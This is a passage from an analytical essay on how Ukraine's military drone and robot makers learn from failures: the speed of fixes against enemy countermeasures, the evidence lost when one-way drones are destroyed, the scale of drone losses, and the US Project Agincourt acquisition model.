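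Makers need contact with soldiers as much as they need data. CSIS reports that Delta grew out of a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in 2016, and that it gained functions as units needed them. Skydio's staff also sought this contact by visiting Ukraine. Engineers at the front can ask pilots what they saw just before a crash, which a log file may not show.

There are no public statistics on how long Ukraine usually takes to fix a fault, and examples vary widely. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that software for the final approach had been unworkable on small, cheap drones 13 months earlier, but that reports of drones using it had begun to appear in autumn 2024. This new capability took less than a year. The Ptashka-17, which was designed to fly within Starlink's speed limits, was unveiled seven weeks after the October restrictions, though its makers may have started work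 earlier, and unveiling a drone isn't the same as supplying it. Changing a setting can take minutes, while a new antenna needs parts and factory time.

The time matters because the enemy also makes changes. If a new countermeasure appears every C days and each correction takes F days, the corrected software is up to date for at most

(C − F) / C

of the time. With a countermeasure every 30 days and a correction in 14, that is 53%. Cutting the correction time to seven days raises it to 77%. If corrections take 45 days, each one arrives after the enemy has moved on. This is a simplification, since old countermeasures don't disappear and an earlier fix may still be useful, but it shows why an army can correct every fault it finds and still be behind.

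### What a destroyed drone leaves behind

Correcting a failure also requires evidence of what happened, and a one-way attack drone normally destroys the evidence it carries. The crew can study any video the drone sends before impact, but if it loses its link and continues by itself, the recording ends when the software takes over, and engineers miss the part they most need to see.

This makes the surviving data misleading. In a hypothetical but plausible case, 60 of 100 drones keep their video link to the end, and the software misses the target on 10% of those flights. The other 40 lose the link, and the software misses on 40% of those flights because conditions are worse. The footage shows a miss rate of 10%, but the rate across all 100 flights is 22%. Engineers who train the next version only on that footage will improve it mainly for the easier flights.

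Operators can recover some of the lost evidence by watching the attack through a second drone, as reconnaissance crews often do. The attacking drone can also send a still picture before it enters the jammed area. At 0.4 megabits per second, a 50-kilobyte image takes one second to send. The picture would show whether the software had marked the right object, but not why the drone missed afterwards.

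A supply robot can store its recordings and transfer them when it returns to the depot, so it can report failures without a link. Even a robot that breaks down may be recoverable, unless it is stuck where fetching it would cost lives. Autonomous machines that never come back largely can't report their failures, because they are meant to work without a link. Onboard autonomy is therefore much easier to improve in reusable robots than in one-way weapons.

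An enemy who recovers a wrecked drone may learn more from it than its makers do. The drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 sent no radio signals, so Russia's engineers had to rely on other observers or news reports, while Ukrainian specialists could study the wreckage. CSIS argues that Russia is "learning from every engagement", but it is probably learning from only some, with a delay and from incomplete information. CSIS also says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, which is hard to reconcile with its own statement that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, although Russia has come closest.

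Some errors are too serious to accept as part of a learning process, because they kill friendly troops or civilians, or draw another country into the war. Militaries therefore usually limit what a machine may do while it is unproven. It might carry supplies before it is armed, or attack only targets that a person has marked. These limits slow learning about the most dangerous functions, which then have to be tested on ranges with dummy targets. Results there can be far better than at the front, as they were for the HX-2.

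### Learning from cheap losses

Supporters of rapid deployment reply that war speeds up learning because unmanned machines cost little to replace and armies use many of them. Peacetime programmes may avoid trials that could wreck an expensive prototype, but an army that loses drones every day has no reason to spare them hard tests.

The scale of drone use in Ukraine supports this reply. CSIS says Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. If it uses 200,000 and each flies once, a fault that appears on one flight in 1,000 will occur 200 times a month. Even if only 5% of those failures leave useful evidence, engineers have ten cases to study. A test range that makes 50 flights a month would have to wait 20 months, on average, for the fault to appear once.

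However, Ukraine has around 400 types of drones. If the flights were spread evenly and each type had its own software, each type would make 500 flights a month. The fault would then occur once every two months in each type and produce a useful record once every 40 months. Real fleets are less evenly divided, and developers of a guidance module sold for many drones can learn from all of them. To learn quickly from its losses, an army therefore has to share software, or at least records, across many machines. Sharing software makes common-cause failure more likely. Sharing only the records avoids that added risk but requires competing companies to reveal their failures.

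The United States is trying to copy some of this speed. Under Project Agincourt, its programme for autonomous warfare, the Pentagon plans to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in large numbers and which to drop, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This should remove bad products faster than a paper review would, but choosing between products doesn't correct their faults. An army that drops a robot over a small software fault may lose a good design and buy one whose faults haven't appeared yet.

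CSIS also recommends starting in exercises, with systematic analysis after each mission of how the software behaved and where it failed. In exercises, engineers can recover logs and wreckage that they often can't get in war. Exercises are less good at reproducing an enemy who keeps inventing new tricks, although an army could pay a separate team to play that enemy and reward it for every robot it stops.

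Losing a cheap robot also matters more when people depend on it. A water carrier may cost only a few thousand dollars, but if it fails on the way to soldiers who have run out of water, somebody may have to carry the next load along the same road on foot. One way to limit this risk is to send two robots, one running the new software and one running an older version, so that the second can still deliver if the first fails. This lets the army test the new software in combat, but it requires an extra robot and leaves a second set of tracks for the enemy to notice.
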